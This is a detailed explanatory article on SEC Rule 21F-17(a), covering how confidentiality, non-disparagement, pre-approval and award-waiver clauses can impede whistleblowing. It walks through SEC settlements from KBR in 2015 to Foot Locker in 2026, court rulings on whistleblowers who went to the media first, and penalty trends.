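# SEC Rule 21F-17 and agreements that impede whistleblowing

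## What Rule 21F-17(a) says and what it protects

Rule 21F-17(a) is a regulation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the markets in shares and bonds. The rule, in force since 12 August 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of the securities laws. It addresses a common problem. For example, an accountant discovers that her company has been recording sales that never took place. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, and now that she is leaving, the company offers her severance pay in return for signing another. The false sales records are confidential business information, so on a plain reading both agreements cover them. A court might well refuse to enforce either one, but she does not know that, and the fear of being sued or having to repay the severance may keep her quiet.

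The SEC brought its first case over such an agreement in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. In 2024, a complaint about OpenAI's agreements made the rule part of the debate over what AI companies may ask of departing staff.

### The programme behind the rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, creating a whistleblower programme that works mainly by paying people. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information earns an award if the information leads to a successful action with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), awards in a case must total between 10 and 30 percent of the sanctions. If the SEC collects $20 million, one or more whistleblowers would receive a total of $2 million to $6 million. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak,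 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before.

A whistleblower can stay anonymous by filing a tip through a lawyer, and the SEC must withhold information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity. Employers may not retaliate against people who report, and a whistleblower can sue an employer that does.

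The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011, along with the other rules that put the whistleblower programme into effect. In the adopting release, it said that Congress had wanted to encourage reports through financial incentives, a ban on retaliation and guarantees of confidentiality. The SEC quoted that passage in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), a settled order against the sports-shoe retailer, and explained that it had adopted Rule 21F-17 to fulfil the same purpose. Presumably, the SEC reasoned that an award of several million dollars would do little to encourage an accountant who believed that her contract forbade her to claim it or to call the SEC.

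### The wording, piece by piece

The rule is a single sentence that begins "No person", so it binds companies, their executives, their lawyers and anyone else, whether or not they employ the would-be whistleblower. It protects "an individual", which includes former staff, contractors, customers and investors. For example, the SEC sued Collectors Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, and its chief executive over confidentiality agreements that barred investors from talking to the agency. In November 2021 a federal court in New York held that both had violated the rule by making the agreements and then trying to enforce them, as The National Law Review reported.

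No one may take "any action to impede" the communication. The rule introduces "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" with the word "including", so other conduct can break the rule too. The SEC treats merely using an offending clause as an action. It found that Foot Locker had violated the rule even though it knew of no instance in which the company had enforced the clause or an employee had stayed silent because of it.

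Bishop (2024), in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad". Read literally, Bishop argues, it would catch an airline that delays the flight of a whistleblower on the way to a meeting with the SEC, and it would override the seal of confession. Nobody expects the SEC to pursue a priest. Still, the examples are fair as a reading of the text, which contains almost no limit on the kind of conduct it covers. In practice the limits come from the SEC's choice of cases. (Bishop also doubts that Section 21F gave the SEC the power to write so wide a rule, since the statute itself expressly bans only retaliation.)

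The rule protects "communicating directly with the Commission staff". A company may therefore run an internal hotline and encourage people to use it, but it may not require them to report to the SEC through the hotline or its legal department.

The last element is the subject of the report, "a possible securities law violation". Because the violation need only be "possible", the accountant does not have to prove the fraud before she calls, and the rule covers her even if the sales turn out to be genuine. The words "securities law" are more restrictive. They cover false accounts, misleading statements to investors, insider trading and the bribery of foreign officials by listed companies. They do not cover an unsafe product or an underpaid workforce unless there is also a securities violation, for instance because the company told investors that the product was safe. Some other agencies fill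 part of the gap. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) notes that the Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, have similar provisions in their own whistleblower programmes.

The rule has one exception, which allows a person to enforce confidentiality agreements about certain information "related to the legal representation of a client". The exception refers to two other provisions in the SEC's rules, which cover confidential communications between lawyer and client and what people learn while doing legal work for a client. A law firm can therefore hold its staff to their duty to keep a client's secrets. The exception covers much less than everything the lawyers have looked at. Our accountant found the false sales in the ledgers while doing her own job, and the company cannot bring the ledgers under the exception by discussing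 them with counsel afterwards.

### Why the recipient matters

Rule 21F-17(a) does not protect interviews with reporters or posts online. A company can forbid both without violating the rule, as long as people remain free to communicate with the SEC. The SEC's rules on awards draw a similar line, and in 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided several cases about it. Those cases concern who gets paid rather than what a contract may forbid, but they show how much a whistleblower can lose by telling the wrong person first.

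In the best documented case, a man known only as John Doe gave the news media information about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the coverage and opened an investigation. Within days, a congressional committee asked Doe for an interview, and he agreed. The SEC contacted him in the following months. Doe filed the agency's official tip form more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him, and later applied for an award. Nobody disputed that his information was original or that it had led to sanctions above $1 million. Two other whistleblowers in the same matter received $12 million, according to Courthouse News.

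In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Doe challenged the SEC's refusal to give him an award because he had not come forward "voluntarily". Under the SEC's rules, a submission is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC, Congress or another listed authority asks for the information, and the press is not a listed authority. Judge Rogers (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, upheld that reading in April. Doe had argued that the refusal violated the First Amendment by punishing speech to the press. Rogers answered that the SEC had denied the award because Doe failed to tell the SEC, and that he could have told the SEC first or told it and the press at the same time.

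Doe did win on one point. He had asked the SEC to waive the requirement, citing two earlier cases in which it had done so, and the SEC dismissed the request in a footnote without addressing either case. The court found this inadequate and sent the request back to the SEC for a new decision, so Doe may still be paid.

He has also sought further review of the main ruling. The D.C. Circuit declined in June to rehear the case, and Doe (2026), in *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr. for an Extension*, then asked for more time to petition the Supreme Court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Doe wants to argue that the D.C. Circuit should have applied that change to his case instead of holding that he had raised his argument about the meaning of "voluntarily" too late. The Chief Justice extended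 the deadline for a petition to 20 November 2026 on 3 September, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The April ruling stands unless the Supreme Court takes up the case and reverses it.

A second tipster who went to the media first lost in the D.C. Circuit in September. He had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and went to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that the man's disclosure had started the investigation. Jones, who is a whistleblower herself, criticizes the ruling and argues that people in this position rarely know the procedure. Her complaint is reasonable because, by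 her account, the man filed only after an SEC official urged the journalist to suggest it.

People who report inside the company can also miss out on an award. In May, the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered the case of a woman whose internal complaint led her employer to report the matter to the government, resulting in a penalty. She got no award because she sent nothing to the SEC herself until the case was over. Even a timely tip may not be enough if the same material is already public. Whistleblower Network News, in *National Whistleblower Center Advocates for Media First Whistleblowers in the Eleventh Circuit*, describes two people who filed with the SEC in time but had also published their reports online. SEC staff independently found the online versions and started from those, and the agency denied the award, reasoning that the tip had not "led to" the case.

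Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement takes two risks by going to the press before the SEC. They can lose the award, and they can breach their contract, because Rule 21F-17(a) does not lift the agreement's restrictions on talking to the press. Going to the SEC first avoids only the first risk. Rogers noted that the SEC's rules do not penalise someone who speaks to the press afterwards, but an employer may still sue.

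### Retaliation, private lawsuits and contract claims

Rule 21F-17(a) is separate from the ban on retaliation in Section 21F, though people often confuse the two. If the company fires the accountant because she reported the false sales to the SEC, that is retaliation, and she can sue. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* describes this as a private right of action against employers. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who report to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) gives that ruling as a likely reason why tips then rose to a record. Rule 21F-17(a) applies earlier and doesn't require retaliation. If the company has her sign a clause that discourages reporting, it may already have broken the rule, even if she never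 reports anything and loses nothing.

She probably cannot sue over the clause itself. The right to sue in Section 21F covers retaliation, the rule's text creates no private claim, and the SEC brought the cases against Collectors Coffee and Foot Locker. No leading decision seems to settle the point. Her practical remedy is to report the clause to the SEC.

She has a better chance of using the rule as a defense. Suppose the company sues her for breach of contract because she told SEC staff about the false sales. The lawsuit is then an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a report to the SEC, which the rule expressly forbids, and it would be odd for a court to help. There is little case law on this. In *UL v. Callington*, decided in August 2025, a federal judge in Illinois wrote that whistleblowers "may receive some protection" from contract liability when they disclose information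 to the appropriate government authority. The judge made this remark in passing, about whistleblower law in general, because Joshua Callington had not gone to an agency.

Callington, who audited suppliers' working conditions for UL, became a named source for a *New York Times* article on auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had taken more than 76,000 documents and given some of them to the newspaper. It dismissed him and sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreements, among other claims. He asked the judge to strike the suit under an Oregon law against lawsuits that suppress speech on public matters. She accepted that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but held that the whistleblower statutes established no public policy protecting disclosures to the press, as Arnold & Porter recount. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press'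 *Whistleblowers not protected for leaks to the media*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects whistleblowers at public companies, does not cover disclosures to the press.

### The clauses to look for

Wording that impedes whistleblowing is usually general and happens to cover the SEC along with everyone else. Few companies explicitly forbid people to speak to the SEC. Most of the problematic wording is found in a few types of clause, which can appear in an employment contract, a staff handbook or a separation agreement, the contract a departing employee signs in return for severance pay or some other benefit.

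The most familiar is the non-disclosure agreement, or NDA. It forbids a person to reveal specified information, such as "all non-public information about the company's business", and may be a separate contract or a paragraph in a longer one. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and telling the SEC that the company has committed fraud is criticism. Such a clause can apply where an NDA does not, because it covers true statements and facts that are not secret.

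A pre-approval clause requires a person to get the company's consent before speaking to outsiders. Callington's agreements had one, which prohibited disclosing confidential information without UL's prior written permission. If "outsiders" includes regulators, the accountant has to ask the company for permission to report it.

Many agreements also contain a carve-out, a sentence that exempts reports to government agencies from the restrictions. Arnold & Porter advises companies to state explicitly that employees remain free to report to agencies and take part in official proceedings.

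An award waiver leaves a person free to report but requires her to give up any whistleblower award that might follow. Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 Foot Locker employees signed separation agreements that combined a waiver with a carve-out. One sentence confirmed that the employee could file a charge with a government agency, including the SEC, or take part in its investigation, and the next waived the employee's right to "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted.

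## How to tell whether an agreement breaks the rule

Five questions, taken in order, will show whether most clauses break the rule. The first is whether the rule applies. If it does, a bad answer to any of the other four is usually enough for a violation. Each question comes from cases that ended in a settled order, which is an SEC decision and penalty that the company accepts, usually without admitting or denying the findings. No court tests the reasoning in these orders, but they show how the SEC interprets contracts, and anyone who drafts or signs a contract has to take that interpretation into account.

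### 1. Whom does the rule bind and protect?

The rule binds nearly everyone, including companies with no shares on a stock exchange. Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology company, was privately held when it had departing employees sign away their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC (2023) imposed a penalty of $225,000, and the head of its Denver office warned both private and public companies. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* reports that 22 people had signed, and describes the case as the first against a private company that was neither a broker nor an investment adviser. Private companies can also break the securities laws, for instance by showing false sales figures to investors who buy their shares, so their staff may have something to report.

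The rule protects contractors and investors as well as employees, and the J.P. Morgan case below concerned a firm's clients.

### 2. Must the signer ask or tell the company first?

KBR, the Houston engineering contractor in the SEC's first case under the rule, regularly investigated complaints from its staff, including allegations of securities violations. Its investigators had witnesses sign a form at the start of the interview, as they had since before the rule existed. The form prohibited witnesses from discussing the interview or its subject matter "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. A witness who had seen false accounts therefore needed permission from the company's lawyers before describing them to the SEC.

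The SEC found that this wording broke the rule (*In the Matter of KBR, Inc.*, 2015), and KBR paid $130,000. The company added a paragraph to the form stating that witnesses could report possible violations to any government agency without authorization and without telling KBR. It also had to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old form since August 2011, and to send them a copy of the order and a statement that they did not need the general counsel's permission to talk to an agency.

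Requiring employees to notify the company causes the same problem as requiring them to ask permission. BlueLinx, a building products distributor, let former employees disclose confidential information when the law required it, but only after they gave written notice to its legal department. The SEC objected that employees had to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay (*In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc*, 2016). Whistleblowers can otherwise stay anonymous, so giving notice meant losing a significant protection.

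Some companies' agreements make employees pay for disclosing confidential information. Brink's, the security company, prohibited employees from disclosing such information to any third party without prior written approval. The KBR case gave it reason to add a carve-out for whistleblowers. Willkie (2022) recounts that it instead added a liquidated damages clause, which set in advance the $75,000 an employee would owe for a breach, and used the new agreement for the 2,000 to 3,000 people it hired in the United States each year. The SEC (2022) found that Brink's had put whistleblower protections into executives' severance agreements in January 2017 but kept the old wording for rank-and-file employees until April 2019. The agency fined Brink's $400,000.

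A requirement can break the rule even if it isn't in a contract. Guggenheim Securities' compliance manual told employees to get approval from the legal or compliance department before initiating contact with the SEC, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*.

### 3. May the signer start the contact, or only answer?

An agreement can break the rule even if it expressly allows the signer to talk to the SEC. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and advisory business, regularly asked clients to sign a release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 clients signed, for amounts between about $1,000 and $165,000. They promised not to sue and to keep confidential the settlement and all information "relating in any way to the Account".

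One sentence in the agreement allowed clients to respond to inquiries from the SEC, other government bodies and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, but nothing allowed them to contact these bodies first. A client who suspected that an adviser had misused her money therefore had to wait for the SEC to ask about it, even though the SEC might never learn of the suspected misuse.

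The SEC (2024) censured J.P. Morgan Securities and imposed an $18 million penalty. The firm had itself reported some of the disputes to FINRA, but the SEC held that this did not mitigate the release's wording. After SEC staff raised the problem, the firm rewrote the release and wrote to clients who had received the original, telling them they could contact regulators voluntarily.

An exception for disclosures "required by law" has the same weakness. It covers answering a subpoena but not making a voluntary phone call. The verbs in a clause help show which kind of disclosure it covers. "Respond" and "comply" describe someone who waits for a question, while "report" and "contact" describe someone who can go first. The separation agreements at SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas company, were more explicit. They said that former employees could not "voluntarily contact" any government agency about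 a complaint or investigation concerning the company, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017).

### 4. Does the agreement take away the award or ask about past complaints?

In 2013, nearly two years after the rule took effect, BlueLinx revised its severance agreements. The new agreements confirmed that employees could file a charge with the SEC but required them to waive "any monetary recovery" from doing so. About 160 people signed agreements with this waiver and the duty to notify the legal department. The SEC reasoned that BlueLinx had removed the financial incentive that Congress had made the basis of the programme. It cited a Senate committee report that called the minimum payout a critical component, given the enormous risk whistleblowers take. BlueLinx paid $265,000. Monolith used a similar waiver, as did Foot Locker, which the SEC penalised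 in 2026.

The SEC reads "impede" most broadly when it applies the word to award waivers, because a person who has waived an award can still report to the SEC. But the accountant with the false sales records may never work in her industry again if she reports. A possible award of $2 million might persuade her to take that risk, and by signing the waiver she would give up that possibility for a few months' pay before she knows what her information is worth.

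Between 2011 and 2023, about 400 employees leaving D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm that runs hedge funds, signed a release declaring that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency. In return, they received deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Although the declaration did not explicitly restrict what employees did after signing, anyone who had already gone to the SEC had to lie or forgo the money, and refusing to sign would have hinted to the firm that they had filed a complaint. The release also gave colleagues who expected to leave with deferred pay a reason not to report.

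The firm's employment agreements also barred employees from disclosing confidential information without authorization. The SEC's order *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023) found that both terms violated the rule, and that together they had initially discouraged one former employee from talking to SEC staff. The firm paid $10 million.

### 5. Does a non-disparagement clause reach the SEC?

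NeuStar, a technology company in Virginia, had departing employees promise not to disparage it to a long list of audiences that included regulators and specifically the SEC. Anyone who broke the promise would forfeit all but $100 of their severance pay. At least 246 people signed between August 2011 and May 2015. The SEC's *In the Matter of NeuStar, Inc* (2016) found that the clause had kept at least one of them from communicating with the agency. NeuStar paid $180,000, took regulators off the list and added a sentence allowing former employees to contact federal agencies without the company's approval or knowledge.

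A clause that bans all disparagement without listing audiences is harder to judge. NeuStar's clause was unusually explicit, so the order does not settle whether a clause that doesn't mention regulators breaks the rule. But KBR's form did not mention the SEC either, and the SEC still read its general ban as covering reports to the agency. It is safer to assume that a promise not to disparage the company to anyone covers statements to the SEC unless the agreement makes an exception.

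### When a carve-out cures the problem

The replacement wording that companies adopted in these settlements is a good guide to what the SEC accepts. A sound carve-out lets the signer contact the SEC on her own initiative and give it documents, without getting the company's consent or notifying it. It also lets her accept an award. Brink's had to add that employees would not owe liquidated damages for giving information to an agency, which makes sense in any contract that sets damages for disclosure.

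Carve-outs fail most often because another sentence in the agreement removes part of the protection. Monolith's agreement disclaimed any intention to limit "in any way" a person's right to file a charge with an agency, but it denied former employees the right to recover money from the proceedings, and the SEC found a violation. BlueLinx's carve-out had a further flaw because it protected a charge only "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so", so a reader would have to research the law to find out what she had agreed to.

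A correction in a separate document may not be enough to fix an agreement. In March 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed its whole staff to say that none of its agreements or policies stopped them from contacting regulators. It updated its handbook and code of ethics at the same time, but did not revise its employment agreement until 2019 or its release until 2023. The SEC treated the unrevised documents as violations despite the email. That seems right to me as common sense, and SandRidge provides some evidence for it.

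SandRidge told current and former employees that its restrictions no longer applied. According to WilmerHale, when the SEC contacted a former employee in February 2016, the employee declined through a lawyer to cooperate because of the separation agreement, and still declined after the SEC pointed to the company's notice.

Companies do not have to copy the wording from any settlement. Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, made this point about the Brink's order in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority* (2022). She agreed that Brink's had broken the rule, but objected that the order required a carve-out for reports to every government agency, when the SEC's authority extends only to communications with the SEC. In her view, a carve-out for the SEC alone would satisfy Rule 21F-17(a). Most companies will still want the broader version, since other agencies have similar rules.

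### Does the company have to intend to silence anyone?

The SEC knew of no KBR employee who had stayed silent because of the form, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The law firm WilmerHale argued at the time that there had been no violation. It said in *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* that an "action to impede" is one taken for the purpose of impeding. The SEC had written of "efforts to impede" when it adopted the rule, but it made no finding that KBR had that purpose.

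WilmerHale made two further arguments. First, the rule's example of a violation is enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, and only "with respect to such communications", which suggests that merely having a general agreement is lawful. Second, KBR had ordinary reasons for confidentiality. Companies keep internal interviews confidential to preserve legal privilege and to stop witnesses from influencing each other's memories. Nobody had shown that employees understood the form to cover reports to the government.

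When the SEC (2015) announced the case, it said that a blanket ban on discussing interviews has a "potential chilling effect" on people's willingness to report, even if the company never enforces the ban. The SEC has kept to this position, and in later cases it has also found "willful" violations without finding that the firm intended to impede reporting. In the J.P. Morgan order, it defined "willful" to mean only that a firm knows what it is doing, even if it does not know that it is breaking a rule.

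WilmerHale has a point that "action to impede" naturally means action taken in order to impede, just as "steps to reduce costs" means steps taken in order to reduce costs. But this reading undercuts the complaint that nobody was silenced, because a company that tried to silence its staff and failed would still have acted with the forbidden purpose. The SEC asks whether the wording would tend to keep people quiet, and requires neither a purpose nor a result. The text of the rule supports that test less clearly than the SEC's orders imply. The SEC's best textual argument is that KBR's form, which warned of dismissal, was already a threat to enforce the confidentiality requirement.

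The SEC has the stronger practical argument. People silenced by a contract rarely tell the SEC, so a rule that required proof of their silence would seldom apply to the most effective clauses. The former employees of NeuStar, D. E. Shaw and SandRidge show that the fear is real, though three known people among well over a thousand signers are weak evidence of how common it is. Requiring a purpose to impede would also excuse companies that keep using an old template without thinking about it, even though the template deters employees just as much. As for privilege, KBR added one paragraph to its form, and the interviews stayed confidential.

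Peirce's votes suggest what a narrower reading of the rule might cover. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (Peirce, 2022), she dissented from a case against a company co-founder who had accessed the computer of an employee with concerns about inflated customer numbers. She cited a dictionary definition of "impede" as putting obstacles in the way, and found that the co-founder had done nothing to obstruct the employee's communication with the SEC. Two months later she supported the finding against Brink's, whose written restriction was an obstacle backed by a financial penalty. No court appears to have decided a case on wording alone. Collectors Coffee also involved conduct, because the company went on to sue investors who had reported it (Stradley Ronon, 2024). For now, the SEC will probably judge a clause by what it says and give little weight to why the company wrote it.

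### A clause tested and redrafted

Suppose the accountant's employer offers her this invented clause when she leaves:

> In return for twelve weeks' pay, the Employee will keep all non-public information about the Company confidential and will say nothing that could damage its reputation, unless the Company agrees in writing or the law requires disclosure. The Employee may answer questions from government agencies but gives up any payment that results. The Employee confirms that she has made no complaint about the Company to any agency.

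The rule applies, whether or not the company is listed. She needs written consent to report the false sales, as KBR's witnesses did. The permission to answer questions does not help her, because she wants to make the first call and the SEC has not asked her anything. She would lose any award, and if she has already filed a tip she cannot truthfully sign the last sentence. The promise to protect the company's reputation has no exception for a voluntary report either. A version that avoids these problems might read:

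> In return for twelve weeks' pay, the Employee will keep the Company's non-public information confidential and will not disparage the Company. Neither these promises nor any other agreement or policy of the Company restricts her dealings with the SEC or another government agency. She may approach an agency on her own initiative, report a possible violation of law, and hand over documents. She needs no permission, does not have to tell the Company, and may keep any award. The Company will not withhold or reclaim her pay for doing any of this.

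The agreement no longer includes the declaration about past complaints. If the company wants to know whether she is suing it, it can ask only about lawsuits. Its lawyers may also want to exclude privileged documents from what she can hand over, as D. E. Shaw did in its 2019 carve-out, and the rule's exception for legal work allows this to some extent. The agreement still bars her from giving the sales ledgers to a newspaper.

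## How the SEC brings a case, sets the penalty and defends the rule

Foot Locker's separation agreements did well on most of the questions above. A carve-out let departing employees approach the SEC themselves, without asking the company first or telling it. The agreements still cost the company $148,000, because the sentence after the carve-out took away any whistleblower award.

### Foot Locker, from clause to penalty

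Foot Locker used several templates for layoffs, individual dismissals and resignations, and every agreement the 148 people signed contained the waiver. The signers included senior executives and staff in finance and legal, who are among the most likely to come across false accounts.

Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it. It missed some templates, so the old wording stayed in use until June. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) says that the company corrected the last templates only after SEC staff contacted it in June 2024, but Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law-firm blog, says that it had finished before any contact. The order gives no date for the contact, so it confirms neither account. However, the SEC credited Foot Locker for steps it took "promptly after being approached", which suggests that some work remained when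 staff contacted it.

Foot Locker did not contest the case. It made a formal settlement offer, which the SEC accepted, and the SEC opened the proceeding, set out its findings and imposed the penalty in a single document. The findings do not bind anyone else. The SEC ordered Foot Locker not to violate the rule again and to pay the penalty within 30 days. It took the company's cooperation into account but still imposed a penalty, even though Foot Locker had started fixing the problem early. The order does not require the company to tell the 148 signers that they may claim awards after all, whereas KBR had to contact the people who had signed its form.

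Foot Locker settled "without admitting" the SEC's findings. The traditional wording was "without admitting or denying", because for decades the SEC did not let settling companies publicly deny its findings. Debevoise notes that the SEC dropped this policy on 18 May 2026, four days before the Foot Locker order. A company can now pay the penalty and publicly deny wrongdoing.

The SEC did not explain how it arrived at $148,000, but the penalty is exactly $1,000 per agreement, and Debevoise suggests that this could become a benchmark. A signer might lose far more than $1,000, because the award in even the smallest qualifying case would be at least $100,000 once the SEC had collected the money. The $148,000 penalty is far below the $1 million threshold for awards, so an employee who reported only a clause like Foot Locker's would probably receive nothing for the tip.

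### How penalties moved from 2015 to 2026

The table lists the main settlements. CBRE, a commercial property firm, is the only company in it from before 2024 that has not already been mentioned. According to Workforce Bulletin, it paid $375,000, less than two weeks after the SEC penalised Monolith.

| Year | Firm | Type of clause | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR | Permission needed to discuss internal interviews | $130,000 |
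| 2016 | BlueLinx | Notice to the company, award waiver | $265,000 |
| 2016 | NeuStar | Non-disparagement clause naming the SEC | $180,000 |
| 2022 | Brink's | Prior approval, with $75,000 in damages for a breach | $400,000 |
| 2023 | Monolith | Award waiver | $225,000 |
| 2023 | CBRE | Declaration of no past complaints | $375,000 |
| 2023 | D. E. Shaw | Confidentiality, declaration of no past complaints | $10 million |
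| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Clients could answer the SEC but not contact it | $18 million |
| 2024 | Three advisory firms | Limits on clients' contact with the SEC | $240,000 together |
| 2024 | Seven public companies | Award waivers and other restrictions | Over $3 million together |
| 2025 | Two Sigma (two advisers) | Declaration of no past complaints, plus unrelated violations | $90 million in all |
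| 2026 | Foot Locker | Award waiver | $148,000 |

Dividing each penalty by the number of people known to have signed shows the change more clearly. NeuStar paid about $730 a signer and BlueLinx about $1,660. Monolith paid roughly $10,200, D. E. Shaw $25,000 and J.P. Morgan Securities almost $50,000. Foot Locker paid $1,000, a return to the 2016 level. No formula explains these figures. Large financial firms that the SEC regulates directly paid the two highest rates, and in D. E. Shaw's case the SEC also found that the wording had actually discouraged someone from talking to the agency.

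The number of cases rose along with the penalties. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* counted 14 in roughly the rule's first ten years. Arnold & Porter (2024) reported that the SEC then brought 11 in the fiscal year ending September 2024, a record and double the year before. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting director of enforcement, explained in a speech that November that an earlier series of cases had improved compliance for a while, "but then things slipped", and that he hoped larger penalties would have a more lasting effect. The National Law Review's *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule* identifies J.P. Morgan's $18 million as the largest penalty for violating this rule alone.

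Ten firms settled with the SEC within one week in September 2024. On 4 September, the brokerage and advisory firm Nationwide Planning Associates and two affiliates agreed to pay a combined $240,000. Their agreements to compensate clients for losses had restricted those clients from going to the SEC on their own initiative, much as J.P. Morgan's had on a larger scale. The law firm Troutman advised other firms to review their confidentiality agreements to avoid similar cases.

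On 9 September, seven public companies, including the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, agreed to pay more than $3 million in total. The National Law Review reports that their employment, separation and other agreements required people to give up whistleblower awards, among other restrictions. Bishop noted that some of the agreements were with contractors and consultants. The penalties averaged about $430,000 for the seven companies and $80,000 for the three advisory firms, so J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty had not become typical.

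Most of the $90 million penalty from January 2025 appears to have been for violations unrelated to Rule 21F-17. The main charge was that Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, which manage hedge funds, had known for years about weaknesses in the computer models that guided their trading and had failed to fix them. The SEC also found that the firms had departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency, as D. E. Shaw had done. There seems to be no public breakdown of the $90 million, but two months earlier Wadhwa had described $18 million as the record for a violation of this rule alone. Even if the clause had matched that record, $72 million would have been for the other violations.

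### Fewer cases under Paul Atkins

After January 2025, the SEC went sixteen months without another settlement under the rule. The settlement with Foot Locker was the first under Paul Atkins, whom President Trump chose to succeed Gary Gensler as chair.

In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026), under new leadership, criticised an "unprecedented rush" to file cases before the presidential inauguration and said it had refocused enforcement on fraud. It singled out 95 actions brought since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep records of their employees' messages, and objected that these cases identified no direct harm to investors. The same objection could also be made to a Rule 21F-17 case over a separation agreement that nobody enforced. Morgan Lewis' *Current Developments in SEC Enforcement for Public Companies and a Look Ahead* (2026) describes a "precipitous drop" in enforcement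 against public companies, particularly after 21 January 2025.

A general slowdown explains only part of the fall. The SEC (2026) filed 348 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, about a quarter fewer than the 456 it filed the year before. Actions under Rule 21F-17(a) fell from 11 in fiscal 2024 to apparently one in fiscal 2026. The rule had also become less prominent in the SEC's own reporting. Its fiscal 2025 whistleblower report to Congress covers awards, denials and frivolous claims but mentions no cases about agreements.

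Lawyers read the Foot Locker case in different ways. Regulatory Oversight sees "clear continuity" with Gensler's SEC and expects more cases. PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026) also takes it as a sign that the SEC will keep focusing on such violations. Debevoise more cautiously suggests that the current SEC may bring fewer cases but will still pursue wording that its staff regard as clearly unlawful. Pillsbury stresses that the SEC acted even though there was no fraud or investor harm and the company had cooperated and fixed the problem.

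Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) argues that the SEC has become more selective about its cases but applies the whistleblower rules as strictly as ever. Its claim that the SEC "over-enforce[s]" these rules is overstated, since the SEC brought only one small case in sixteen months. The paper also cites shrinking awards, but these had grown again by the end of September. Freshfields is right, however, that the SEC has not softened its interpretation. Six weeks after criticising cases without direct investor harm, the SEC penalised an award waiver even though it knew of nobody the waiver had silenced.

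The case is weaker evidence that the SEC is looking for new violations. If Debevoise is right that staff contacted Foot Locker in June 2024, the investigation began under Gensler, and Atkins inherited it. The SEC under Atkins chose to finish the case rather than drop it, which is some evidence but does not show that staff are opening others. For now, "rare and cheap exception" describes the enforcement better than "continuity" does, even though the rule's meaning has not changed.

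No further case under the rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the SEC does not seem to have proposed changing the rule. Jaeger (2026) reported in July, in *CFTC proposes to amend Whistleblower Rule, signals more enforcement activity*, that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had proposed to amend its own whistleblower rule, but that proposal leaves Rule 21F-17(a) unchanged. Companies would still be unwise to take the lack of new SEC cases as permission. Foot Locker paid almost two years after it stopped using the waiver, and under a different SEC chair from the one in office when its employees signed.

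### Did the SEC have the power to make the rule?

An agency can make only the rules that Congress has authorised. Section 21F lets the SEC issue rules that are "necessary or appropriate to implement" the section, as long as they fit the section's purposes. Bishop emphasises the word "implement". Section 21F bars employers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but it does not bar anyone from impeding them. In his view, the SEC added a new prohibition rather than implementing one that Congress had written.

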